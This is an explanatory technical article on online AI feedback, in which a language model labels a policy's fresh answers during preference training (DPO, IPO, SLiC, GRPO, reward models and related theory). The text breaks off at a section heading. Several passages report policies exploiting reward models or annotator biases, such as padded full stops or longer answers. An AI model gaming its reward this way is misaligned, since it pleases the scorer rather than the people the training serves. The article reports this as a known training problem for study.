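# Online AI feedback: a language model as preference annotator on fresh samples during training

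## Preference training and where its labels come from

Online AI feedback trains a language model on judgements of its own answers. At every training step, the model writes two answers to a prompt, a second language model picks the better one, and the training algorithm makes answers like the winner more likely. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) named the method, which they shorten to OAIF, in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. It is a recent form of preference training, which was first developed with human labels. The model in training is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and the model that picks the better answer is called the *annotator*.

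A language model that has only been through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows a 405-billion-parameter model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a treaty on plant varieties. Developers fix this in stages. They first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the model to imitate example answers, which produces the SFT baseline, the starting point for preference training. Preference training then targets qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as style and tone. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's book treats preference training as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems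 with checkable answers.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks the better one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores, even though scores seem to carry more information. Before comparisons were used to train language models this way, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare short stretches of behaviour in Atari games and simulated robots, and trained complex behaviours with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

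So little labelling can suffice because a second network, the reward model, learns to stand in for the labeller. Developers usually build it from the SFT baseline, with a new final layer that outputs a single number: the score *r*(*x*, *y*) of answer *y* to prompt *x*. A standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

P(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = σ( *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂) )

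Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training the reward model means minimising, over all the pairs,

loss = −log σ( *r*(*x*, winner) − *r*(*x*, loser) )

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it scores the loser 2 points above the winner, the loss is about 2.13, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

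Once the reward model is trained, people no longer need to judge each answer. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the reward model is trained on human labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the labels come from a language model. Anthropic introduced RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* (2022).

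A policy that chases the score alone tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the SFT baseline:

total reward = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · log[ π(*y* | *x*) / π_SFT(*y* | *x*) ]

The fraction compares how likely the answer is under the current policy, π, with how likely it was under the baseline. The average of its logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the baseline. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give two reasons for the penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

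The penalty only partly solves the problem. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used one and still saw summaries end in superfluous full stops and spaces, possibly because the reward model gave these higher scores. They removed them before showing the summaries to raters. Practice also varies widely. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set the coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that they did not need the penalty at all.

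### Training on the pairs directly

RLHF is laborious because it needs several networks and a policy that generates text throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that avoids most of this.

"Direct Preference Optimization" starts from the known best solution to the RLHF objective, which is reward minus a KL penalty weighted by β. For any reward function, the ideal policy takes the baseline's probabilities, reweights each answer according to its reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The same relation gives the reward for which any given policy would be ideal. That reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the baseline's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term takes a great deal of computation, but it cancels because the Bradley–Terry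 formula uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. The resulting loss trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the winning answer in each pair more likely and the losing one less likely, relative to the baseline. The update is weighted most heavily towards pairs that the policy's implied reward ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

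DPO also removes sampling during training. This saves a lot of computation, but the policy learns only from existing pairs and gets no feedback on the outputs it generates as it trains. Rafailov and colleagues describe taking these pairs from the SFT baseline, but add that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets, whose answers may come from another model.

### Online and offline, on-policy and off-policy

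Preference training is classified both by when feedback arrives and by which model wrote the answers, and the two distinctions are easy to confuse. Training is *online* if feedback arrives during training on answers the policy has just written, and *offline* if it uses a fixed dataset of answers and labels. Data are *on-policy* if the policy in its current state wrote the answers, and *off-policy* if another model or an earlier version of the policy wrote them. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also treat these as separate categories in their survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*.

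In offline training, preference data can start on-policy and become off-policy. Suppose the SFT baseline answers a certain prompt in one of three ways: A 50% of the time, B 45% and C 5%. A developer samples two answers, gets A and B, has a person label B the better, and stores the pair for offline training. At the first training step the pair is on-policy, because the policy is still the SFT baseline. A few thousand steps later, the policy may give C most of the time, B seldom and A almost never. The stored pair is now off-policy, and no label covers the answer the model gives most often. Guo and colleagues formalize this as the gradual shift, in which data sampled from the starting model stop being on-policy as soon as the policy changes. If the dataset came from a different model, there is also an initial shift, and no step is on-policy.

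The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF is online and on-policy, because the reward model scores answers that the policy has just produced. But the reward model was usually trained on older answers, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers diverge from those. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale".

One remedy is to keep collecting human labels while the policy trains. Ziegler and colleagues tried this in 2019, years before OAIF. They retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, using labels for the policy's latest output. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy to an offline-trained one 71% of the time. The two policies did equally well on two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Training had to pause whenever the labellers fell behind. Stiennon and colleagues, who continued the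 summarisation work, went back to large offline batches as part of an effort to get better labels.

Later projects did something in between. Bai and colleagues retrained their models about once a week on new human comparisons. They called this "online" but noted that the usage was unconventional, because they trained a new model each time instead of continuing with the same one. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the model whose training mix included the newer comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023) also reports collecting human labels in weekly batches. Under the strict definition, answers from a week-old checkpoint are off-policy, but Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" similarly loosely, for answers from a recent checkpoint of the model.

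### The two test beds

Most of the human-rated evidence on AI feedback discussed here comes from two collections of prompts and human comparisons.

The first is Reddit TL;DR. Reddit users often end a long post with a one- or two-sentence summary labelled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Stiennon and colleagues filtered about three million of these posts down to 123,169, keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (word fragments) so that length would sway the judgements less. In one post, a 20-year-old about to go on his first date wants tips for a trip to the beach. A supervised model's summary says he is going on a date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. The summary from a model trained on human feedback adds that they are cycling there and that he is nervous. The labeller picks the summary that better conveys the post to someone who will never read it.

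Stiennon and colleagues count 64,832 such comparisons in their release, while Lee and colleagues count 92,000 in the dataset they used. The summaries came from various sources, including several generations of models and the Reddit users themselves, so the pairs are off-policy from the start for any newly trained policy.

The second collection is Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, which Bai and colleagues gathered. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpful set, they asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmless set, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply, so the other reply is treated as the preferred one in training. Bai and colleagues came to regret this choice, because a model can learn from the data what to avoid but little about what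 a good reply to a harmful request looks like. The portions Lee and colleagues used contain over 40,000 training pairs each.

The labels in both collections are noisy. On TL;DR, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. On the Anthropic dialogues, researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An annotator that matched every human label would reproduce many arbitrary choices.

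Experiments on these test beds mostly report a *win rate*, which is how often judges prefer one model's answer to another's on the same prompt. A rate of 50% means the two are level, unless judges can declare ties, since the two rates then need not add up to 100%. Win rates are hard to interpret without knowing the opponent. Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on human feedback, beat the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times its size beat them 43% of the time. Length can also inflate a win rate. Their feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, and correcting for this lowered their win rates by about five percentage points.

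### What a label costs

Fresh answers may be better to learn from, but a single training run would need too many labels for people to provide them all. Guo and colleagues found that a policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 training steps. At 128 prompts per step, that is about 256,000 labelled pairs, nearly three times the whole TL;DR collection. People would also have to label each batch before the policy could learn from it and write the next. A second run would need its own labels, since a different policy writes different answers.

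Language models can label fresh samples fast enough to keep up with training, and they cost less than human labellers. Using prices from September 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 could label a TL;DR comparison for $0.06, against $0.67 for a commercial human labelling service. The GPT-4 figure covers labelling each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and writing a short rationale each time. Neither figure includes the cost of training human labellers or setting up the AI system, and expert labellers would cost more. The estimate is now of historical interest, but it indicates the scale of labelling costs when researchers developed these methods. At those rates, 256,000 labels would have cost about $170,000 from people and $15,000 from GPT-4.

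Lambert estimates that collecting human preference data well still costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and notes that many teams new to this work use AI feedback or existing reward models instead.

Moving from a stored human dataset to OAIF therefore changes both the answers and the labels. The answers now come from the current policy, which should help. The labels now come from another model instead of people, which might hurt, because they may not reflect human judgement at all, or may reflect human biases and add new ones. Does a policy trained on a model's labels of its current answers end up better than one trained on human labels gathered earlier?

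## The training loop, step by step

An OAIF run needs a set of prompts, an SFT baseline, an annotator and a loss function, but no stored answers or labels. For their experiments, Guo and colleagues kept the prompts from the TL;DR and Anthropic collections and set the human comparisons aside. Starting from the SFT baseline, training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt *x*.
2. Sample two answers to *x* from the policy in its current state.
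3. Ask the annotator which answer is better. Call the winner *y*⁺ and the loser *y*⁻.
4. Compute the loss on this pair and adjust the policy's parameters slightly to lower it.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the loop with a prompt asking for places to visit in Paris. One answer recommends Notre-Dame, and the other advises skipping Paris for the countryside. If the annotator prefers the Notre-Dame answer, the update makes that answer more likely relative to the other, and the updated policy generates the next pair.

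Guo and colleagues ran the loop with PaLM 2, a family of Google language models. The policy was the extra-small model (PaLM 2-XS), and the annotator was the large one (PaLM 2-L), which stayed unchanged. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.9. Temperature controls how random each word choice is. Near zero, the two answers would be almost identical, so the annotator would have little basis for preferring one.

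At 128 prompts per step, the first 2,000 steps use about twice as many prompts as the TL;DR dataset has posts, so the posts repeat, each time with new answers. Guo and colleagues tracked their TL;DR runs for about 12,000 steps, or roughly 1.5 million pairs.

### Reading a label from two token probabilities

The annotator's prompt for summaries defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, then gives the Reddit post and two summaries numbered 1 and 2. It ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the natural next token is "1" or "2". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the training program can read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" without having the annotator write out a verdict. The program then rescales the two probabilities to add up to one. If the annotator gives "1" a probability of 0.56 and "2" a probability of 0.24, with the rest spread over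 other tokens, the first summary's rescaled probability is 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70.

Lee and colleagues used this technique before OAIF. They considered extracting the verdict from a written reply, or recording only the winner, but chose the probabilities because they are easy to obtain and carry more information. They also tried a longer version, in which the annotator writes out its reasoning before the program reads the two probabilities. OAIF uses the shorter version, which needs no written text from the annotator.

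Annotators tend to favour an answer partly because of its position in the prompt. This position bias is stronger in smaller models. Both groups therefore query the annotator twice per pair, swapping the answers the second time, and average the results. This doubles the number of queries, to about 512,000 for 2,000 training steps.

Suppose the annotator gives answer A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. The average is 0.575, so A wins. A single query with B first would have favored B, with 0.55. These results are consistent with an underlying preference of 0.575 for A and a position bias that adds 0.125 when A comes first and subtracts 0.125 when it comes second. Averaging cancels the bias exactly only if it is the same size in both orders. On a close pair like this one, a small leftover bias could still decide the label.

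Once the program has a winner, OAIF ignores the size of the lead. An average of 0.575, which is close to a tie, produces the same pair and the same update as an average of 0.99. Lee and colleagues' RLAIF keeps this information by training the reward model on soft labels, such as 0.6 against 0.4. Whether the extra information helps depends on how well the probabilities track real differences in quality. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to use preference logits, the raw values behind such probabilities, directly as a reward. The logits saturated during training and gave nearly the maximum reward for marginal differences, or for none. OAIF avoids this problem because it uses only which response won.

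### From a label to an update

OAIF works with any differentiable loss for preference pairs. Guo and colleagues tested three: DPO, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). All three depend on a single quantity, written here as *h*:

*h* = log[ π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π_SFT(*y*⁺ | *x*) ] − log[ π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π_SFT(*y*⁻ | *x*) ]

As in the KL penalty, π is the current policy and π_SFT is the fixed SFT baseline. Each log-ratio is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. So *h* measures how much further the policy has moved towards the winner than towards the loser. At the start of training the policy equals the baseline, so *h* is zero for every pair.

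The losses differ in how they use *h*. In the formulas, σ is again the logistic function, and β is a positive constant that sets how large *h* should become. Guo and colleagues chose the values of β in preliminary experiments.

| Loss | Formula | β in OAIF | Value at *h* = 0 | Value at *h* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β*h*) | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.554 |
| IPO | (*h* − 1/(2β))² | 1.0 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
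| SLiC | max(0, 1 − β*h*) | 0.002 | 1 | 0.994 |

The last column continues the example. Suppose some way into training the log-ratio is +2 for A and −1 for B. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the baseline to write A, and about 0.37 times as likely to write B. Since A won, *h* = 2 − (−1) = 3. For DPO, β*h* = 0.3, σ(0.3) = 0.574, and −log 0.574 = 0.554, down from 0.693 at the start. (The annotator's probability does not enter the loss, so the match between 0.574 and the annotator's 0.575 is a coincidence.) The policy has already shifted toward A relative to B, so DPO pushes a little less hard than at the start. If the annotator had picked B, *h* would be −3, the loss would be 0.854, and the push would be about a third stronger than it is with A as the winner.

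DPO always rewards a larger *h*, though with diminishing returns. IPO has a target for *h* of 1/(2β), which is 0.5 at Guo and colleagues' setting. At *h* = 3 the policy is past this target, so the IPO update makes A *less* likely relative to B, even though the annotator chose A. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains that IPO's squared loss keeps the policy's relative preference between two answers close to the baseline's. Minimising the DPO loss on a finite set of pairs doesn't guarantee this, and the policy can put all its probability on one answer.

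SLiC is DPO with a hinge loss, which falls linearly to zero and then stays there. With β at 0.002, the loss reaches zero only at *h* = 500, an enormous shift in probabilities. Below that point, every pair has the same weight in the gradient, whether or not the policy already favours the winner.

### Why the gradient stops at the samples

To update the policy, the program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to change each parameter. In OAIF, the parameters affect the loss in two ways. They set the probabilities inside *h*, and they determine which answers the policy generates and therefore which pairs the annotator labels. Offline DPO has only the first effect, because its pairs already exist. The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF has only the second, because the reward model's score for a given answer does not depend on the policy.

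Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, derive the full gradient for DPO with fresh samples. Writing *F* for log σ(β*h*), which is the DPO loss with its sign reversed and so something to maximise, they get

full gradient = E[ *F* · ∇( log π(*y*⁺ | *x*) + log π(*y*⁻ | *x*) ) ] + E[ ∇*F* ]

E stands for the average over prompts and fresh pairs, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. E[∇*F*] is the ordinary DPO gradient. The other term accounts for sampling. It moves the probabilities of both answers in a pair in the same direction, so it doesn't favour the winner over the loser. It steers the policy towards writing pairs that it already ranks as the annotator does.

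Guo and colleagues drop the sampling term by placing a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as a constant, on both sampling and annotation. The program generates the two answers, gets the label, and then handles the pair as if it had come from a stored dataset. Because no gradient has to pass through the annotator, it can be any language model. OAIF also does not need the value network that RLHF typically uses to reduce noise in its gradient estimates.

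Ding and colleagues argue that ignoring the sampling term, as the stop-gradient does, biases training, and they report better results than existing iterative methods with an algorithm that keeps it. But keeping the term can make the objective harder to optimize, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*. They study a simplified class of policies and ask whether Ding and colleagues' objective is strongly concave, meaning shaped like a single dome that gradient steps can reliably climb. They can guarantee this only near the starting point, where β times the distance the parameters have moved is below about 0.174. Further out, curvature from the sampling term can make the objective lose this shape, though adding a KL penalty restores the guarantee within a bounded region. The stop-gradient avoids this complication, but a result for simplified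 policies is little evidence of how often it would matter in a large language model.

With the stop-gradient, the loop no longer minimises one fixed loss, because the pairs change with the policy. For online IPO, Calandriello and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as in self-play, a game in which the policy is trained to produce answers preferred to those of a frozen copy of itself, with a KL penalty for moving away from the baseline. Training can settle only at the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its policy. Online DPO generally has a different objective. If a prompt has two possible answers, the two methods settle at the same policy only when the annotator is indifferent between the answers. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, however, the policy that solves the RLHF objective is also a stationary point of online DPO.

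### Scores in place of comparisons

The annotator can also score one answer at a time. Lee and colleagues do this in direct RLAIF, which uses the annotator's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10, where 1 is awful and 10 is perfect. The program reads the probability of each of the ten possible scores, rescales these to add up to one, and takes the weighted average:

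*s*(*y* | *x*) = 1 · P(1 | *y*, *x*) + 2 · P(2 | *y*, *x*) + … + 10 · P(10 | *y*, *x*)

It then rescales *s* to lie between −1 and 1. If the annotator gives a summary 6 with probability 0.2, 7 with probability 0.5 and 8 with probability 0.3, then *s* = 7.1, which rescales linearly to about 0.36. The weighted average separates this summary from many others that would also get a 7 if only the most likely score were used.

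The update uses a modified version of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A value network estimates the policy's expected reward. If the actual reward is higher, the update makes the answer's tokens more likely, and if it is lower, less likely. The update also includes a KL penalty, as in RLHF. Direct RLAIF needs only one answer per prompt, so there is no answer order to average over, but it again requires a value network.

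It also relies on the annotator to use its scale consistently, and there is evidence that language models are worse at scoring than at comparing. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two models of different strength on descriptions of a simulated lander, where the true reward was known. Both were more accurate when comparing than when scoring, and the gap was wider for the stronger model. That model bunched its scores at the extremes, with 274 descriptions at 0 and 731 at 9, so about half the pairs formed from its scores were ties. When it ranked the descriptions instead, only 2.7% were ties. These were plain scores. Weighted averages would break many of the ties, but the scores would probably still be bunched. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar problem with text, where scores for different answers to one prompt covered only about a quarter of the available range.

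### Win rates within a group

Comparisons can also supply a numerical reward if the policy writes more than two answers. The usual algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of *G* answers, and each answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. The algorithm converts this into an advantage, which measures how the answer did relative to its group:

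*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap limits how much any one update can change the probabilities. The group's mean replaces the value network. Some versions, including the one in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), do not divide by the standard deviation.

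GRPO accepts rewards from any source. Motwani and colleagues have the annotator compare every pair of answers in the group, and set each answer's reward to its win rate:

*r*ᵢ = (number of other answers that answer *i* beats) / (*G* − 1)

If four answers fall into a clear order, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the mean win rate is 1/2 in every group, however good or bad the answers are. Without the division, the advantages in this example are therefore +0.50, +0.17, −0.17 and −0.50. Win rates separate better answers from worse ones within a group, but they cannot show whether the policy is improving over time.

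Motwani and colleagues use a frozen copy of the starting policy as the annotator. The annotator starts with one item from a list of writing criteria and gains another every 100 steps. The newest criterion counts for half the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half. This is meant to give the policy less time to exploit the annotator's weaknesses on any single criterion.

Comparing every pair soon takes a lot of compute, since a group of 8 answers has 28 pairs and a group of 16 has 120. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full set of comparisons with knockout tournaments. In the simplest form, the annotator compares 8 answers in pairs and the winners advance, so a tournament takes 7 comparisons. An answer earns a point for each round it wins. The program can repeat the tournament with new pairings, then add up the points and rescale them within the group.

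Yang and colleagues compared these rewards on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports. After two passes through the training data, a model trained on a single overall score per answer got 32.1 points, the same as the untrained model. All-pairs win rates reached 50.6, and the best tournament reached 55.1. These results support using comparisons, but they need to be read with caution. One method based on absolute scores, which graded each criterion separately, reached 50.7. The ten tournament settings ranged from 46.0 to 55.1, so the best result was partly due to chance. The same language model supplied the training rewards and graded the finished models, which favours any method that is good at producing answers that model rates highly.

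The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a design that needs only one comparison per answer. The annotator compares each answer in the group with the same anchor answer and returns one of five verdicts, from strongly unfavourable to strongly favourable, which the program maps onto a scale from 0 to 1. This design also handles position bias without repeating each comparison in the opposite order. Within a group, the policy's answers all appear in the same position relative to the anchor, so any bonus for that position raises all their rewards together, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. As with order averaging, this works only to the extent that the bonus is the same for every answer.

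### Resampling at intervals

OAIF writes new answers with the latest policy at every step, so generation and training have to wait for each other. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces this waiting by using two copies of the policy. One copy trains while the other writes answers, and the writing copy receives the trained parameters after every *s* updates. Setting *s* = 1 gives online training, and an infinite *s* gives offline training on the starting model's answers. The paper also tests intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates.

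Between synchronisations, the generating model can answer all the prompts in parallel without waiting for the trainer, but its answers lag behind the policy by up to *s* − 1 updates. The parallelism matters most for large models that are slow to generate text. DPO suits this arrangement because its loss does not require the answers to come from a particular model, while the theory behind GRPO is less clear for answers from an older policy. In Lanchantin and colleagues' tests, moderate intervals between synchronisations worked about as well as resampling at every step.

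*SVSR* (2026) trains a model to reason about images. At scheduled intervals, the current policy writes several candidate answers, and a stronger teacher model judges them on correctness, coherence and how well the policy checked its own work. SVSR then discards low-quality or ambiguous pairs before training. OAIF has no such filter, so every pair enters the loss, even when the two answers are nearly tied.

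Researchers often call training in rounds "iterative DPO". Winata and colleagues note that if each round consists of a single batch, it is essentially OAIF, with one possible difference. OAIF always measures *h* against the SFT baseline, while some iterative methods measure it against the policy from the previous round. In those methods, *h* starts each round at zero, so the loss limits how far the policy moves within a round but not how far it moves from the SFT baseline over many rounds.

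### Reward models that go stale

A reward model can replace the language model annotator in training on fresh samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this version of online DPO. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair. Lanchantin and colleagues label their pairs this way, using the existing reward model Athene-RM-8B.

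The answers are then fresh, but the reward model can still become outdated. Suppose it was trained on summaries from the SFT baseline, which were mostly about 30 words long and rarely contained made-up facts. If the policy starts to write 50-word summaries that occasionally include plausible made-up facts, the reward model has to extrapolate, because its training data contains few examples of either. Guo and colleagues point out that earlier online versions of DPO have this weakness. Those versions remove the mismatch between the policy and its training pairs, but not the one between the policy and the reward model's training data.

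OAIF, direct RLAIF and group win rates from a prompted annotator avoid the problem without retraining. The annotator's parameters stay fixed while the policy trains, but they were not fitted to the answers of one early policy. The annotator is a general-purpose model that applies written instructions to whatever text it receives, so a shift in the policy's style is less likely to make its judgments unreliable. It can still have stable biases that the policy learns to exploit. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes subtracting a length penalty because the language model that supplied the rewards favoured longer answers.

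Guo and colleagues tested whether it matters if labels come directly from the large annotator or through a reward model. They trained a policy with online DPO, but took the labels from the reward model they had used for RLAIF. This policy beat the RLAIF policy but won less than 30% of comparisons against the OAIF policy. Gemini Pro, another Google model, judged the comparisons. The online DPO policy and the OAIF policy both learned from fresh samples with the same loss, and their labels originated with the same annotator.

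That fits the staleness explanation but does not isolate staleness as the cause. Guo and colleagues followed Lee and colleagues' training procedure, in which the reward model starts from the extra-small version of PaLM 2, while OAIF used the large version as its annotator. Some of the gap may therefore come from training a much smaller model to reproduce a large model's judgements, which would lower the quality of the labels from the start of training. A cleaner test would compare a reward model and an annotator of the same size, or track the reward model's accuracy as the policy changes.

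A reward model takes little compute to query. In ordinary RLAIF, the large annotator labels only one dataset, so even one that needs a lot of compute may be practical. In OAIF and direct RLAIF, the annotator has to give feedback throughout every training run. Lee and colleagues used the extra-small model as the annotator for direct RLAIF to reduce the compute this requires.

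## Theory: when fresh samples should help

Fresh samples should help because stored answers can cause both kinds of distribution shift described earlier. The initial shift occurs when another model generated the answers, and the gradual shift occurs as training changes the policy. OAIF removes both because the current policy generates every pair.

To check that the initial shift exists, Guo and colleagues compared the probabilities that GPT-2 Large, a small and older language model, gives to its own summaries and to summaries by PaLM 2-S. It gave clearly lower probabilities to PaLM 2-S's summaries, but almost any two different models would show such a gap. The comparison does not measure the gradual shift, or whether either shift makes the trained model worse. A shift may not be harmful, since supervised fine-tuning works by training a model on answers it was unlikely to write.

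### What stored pairs leave unconstrained

To argue that a fixed dataset does harm, we have to show that the loss stops working properly as the policy changes. In the earlier example, the baseline writes A 50% of the time, B 45% and C 5%, and the dataset pairs only A with B. If training cuts the probabilities of A and B to a tenth of their starting values, C rises to 90.5%. For the stored pair, *h* = log 0.1 − log 0.1 = 0, which is its starting value. The DPO loss is therefore unchanged, although the policy now mostly writes C.

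Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, analyse this more generally. For small values of β*h*, the average DPO loss is approximately

loss ≈ 0.693 − (β/2) · E[*h*] + (β²/8) · E[*h*²]

The E[*h*] term rewards moving towards the winners, and the E[*h*²] term penalises moving too far. If the current policy generates the pairs, the gradient of the E[*h*²] term is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence from the baseline. Online DPO therefore contains roughly the penalty that RLHF adds explicitly. If the baseline generated the pairs, this proportionality holds only while the policy stays close to it. Further away, the E[*h*²] term can push probability onto answers outside the dataset. In a toy problem with four possible answers, Nguyen and colleagues found that the gradients of the E[*h*²]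 term and the KL divergence could point in opposing directions at low β, where the policy moves furthest. They cite experiments by Tang and colleagues in which offline methods lost more performance than online ones as the policy drifted.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a DPO update leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if the answer could never appear in the dataset. The proof assumes that each answer can be adjusted separately. In a neural network, an update on one answer also affects similar ones, so a policy can improve on answers outside the data, but without direct feedback on them. Fresh sampling has a similar coverage problem, since the annotator cannot reward a good answer that the policy never writes.

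Nguyen and colleagues try to repair offline training without generating new answers. They multiply each stored pair's loss by an importance weight:

*w* = [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π_SFT(*y*⁺ | *x*)] · [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π_SFT(*y*⁻ | *x*)]

Suppose the policy now writes A 1% of the time, B 9% and C 90%. A stored pair of A and B gets a weight of 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, and a pair of B and C gets 0.2 × 18 = 3.6. B and C make up 4.5% of the baseline's pairs. Multiplying by 3.6 gives 16.2%, which is how often the current policy would produce that pair. On average the weighted loss equals the online loss, provided the baseline and the policy can write the same set of answers.

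The weights can vary enormously around their average. If the policy is 5% more likely than the baseline to choose each token in two 40-token summaries, the weight is 1.05⁸⁰, or about 50, and a few such pairs can dominate training. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weights, which brings back some bias. They report that performance then declines less late in training, especially at low β. The method also needs the probability of each stored summary under whatever wrote it, which is hard to obtain for TL;DR because the summaries came from several models and from Reddit users.

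### A policy that cannot get every comparison right

Fresh samples can also help when a policy is too limited to fit all the labels. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods by the value of the final policy, meaning its average true reward minus β times its KL divergence from the baseline. It assumes unlimited data, exact optimisation, and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward.

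If the policy can represent the ideal solution and the reward model can represent the true reward, RLHF and offline DPO both reach the optimum. Fresh samples can then change only how training gets there and how fast. Shi and colleagues construct a case where online DPO beats both RLHF and offline DPO. It requires that neither the policy nor the reward model can represent its target, and that the reward functions available to the reward model are exactly those implied by the available policies.

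In their example, one prompt has three possible answers, here called good, fair and poor, with rewards of 24, 12 and 0. The baseline writes each a third of the time, and β is 1. The policy has a single parameter *x*, between −4 and 4, and its probabilities are proportional to

good: e^(*x*/2)  fair: e^(−*x*/2)  poor: 1

Raising *x* makes the good answer more likely, but it also makes the fair answer less likely than the poor one, so no value of *x* ranks all three correctly.

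Offline DPO trains on the three possible pairings equally often. The two that include the good answer push *x* up, and the pairing of fair with poor pushes it down. Training settles where σ(*x*) + σ(*x*/2) is almost exactly 3/2, at *x* ≈ 1.51. Online DPO begins with the same mix, but as *x* rises, the policy produces fewer fair answers, so the pairing that pushes *x* down becomes rare. At *x* = 4 it makes up only 1.6% of pairs with two different answers. The upward push stays stronger, so *x* keeps rising all the way to the limit.

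| | Baseline | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 1.51 | 4 |
| Good answer | 33.3% | 59.2% | 86.7% |
| Fair answer | 33.3% | 13.0% | 1.6% |
| Poor answer | 33.3% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Value | 12.0 | 15.6 | 20.3 |

RLHF reaches only the offline result, even though its policy generates fresh answers during reinforcement learning. Its reward model learned from the baseline's pairs and has the same limitation. In this example, the gain comes from *labelling* fresh answers, not just generating them.

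Online DPO does not always have this advantage over offline DPO. Shi and colleagues also consider the case where the good and fair answers both earn 12 and the reward model has no restrictions. The best available policy writes one of the two as often as possible, for a value of 9.9, and RLHF finds it. Offline DPO stays at the baseline value of 8.0, and so does online DPO with a specially adjusted sampler. The results prove that such cases exist but do not show that they are common. Shi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 Large compare online DPO with RLHF, so they do not test whether online DPO beats offline DPO.

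### Fresh losers and fixed winners

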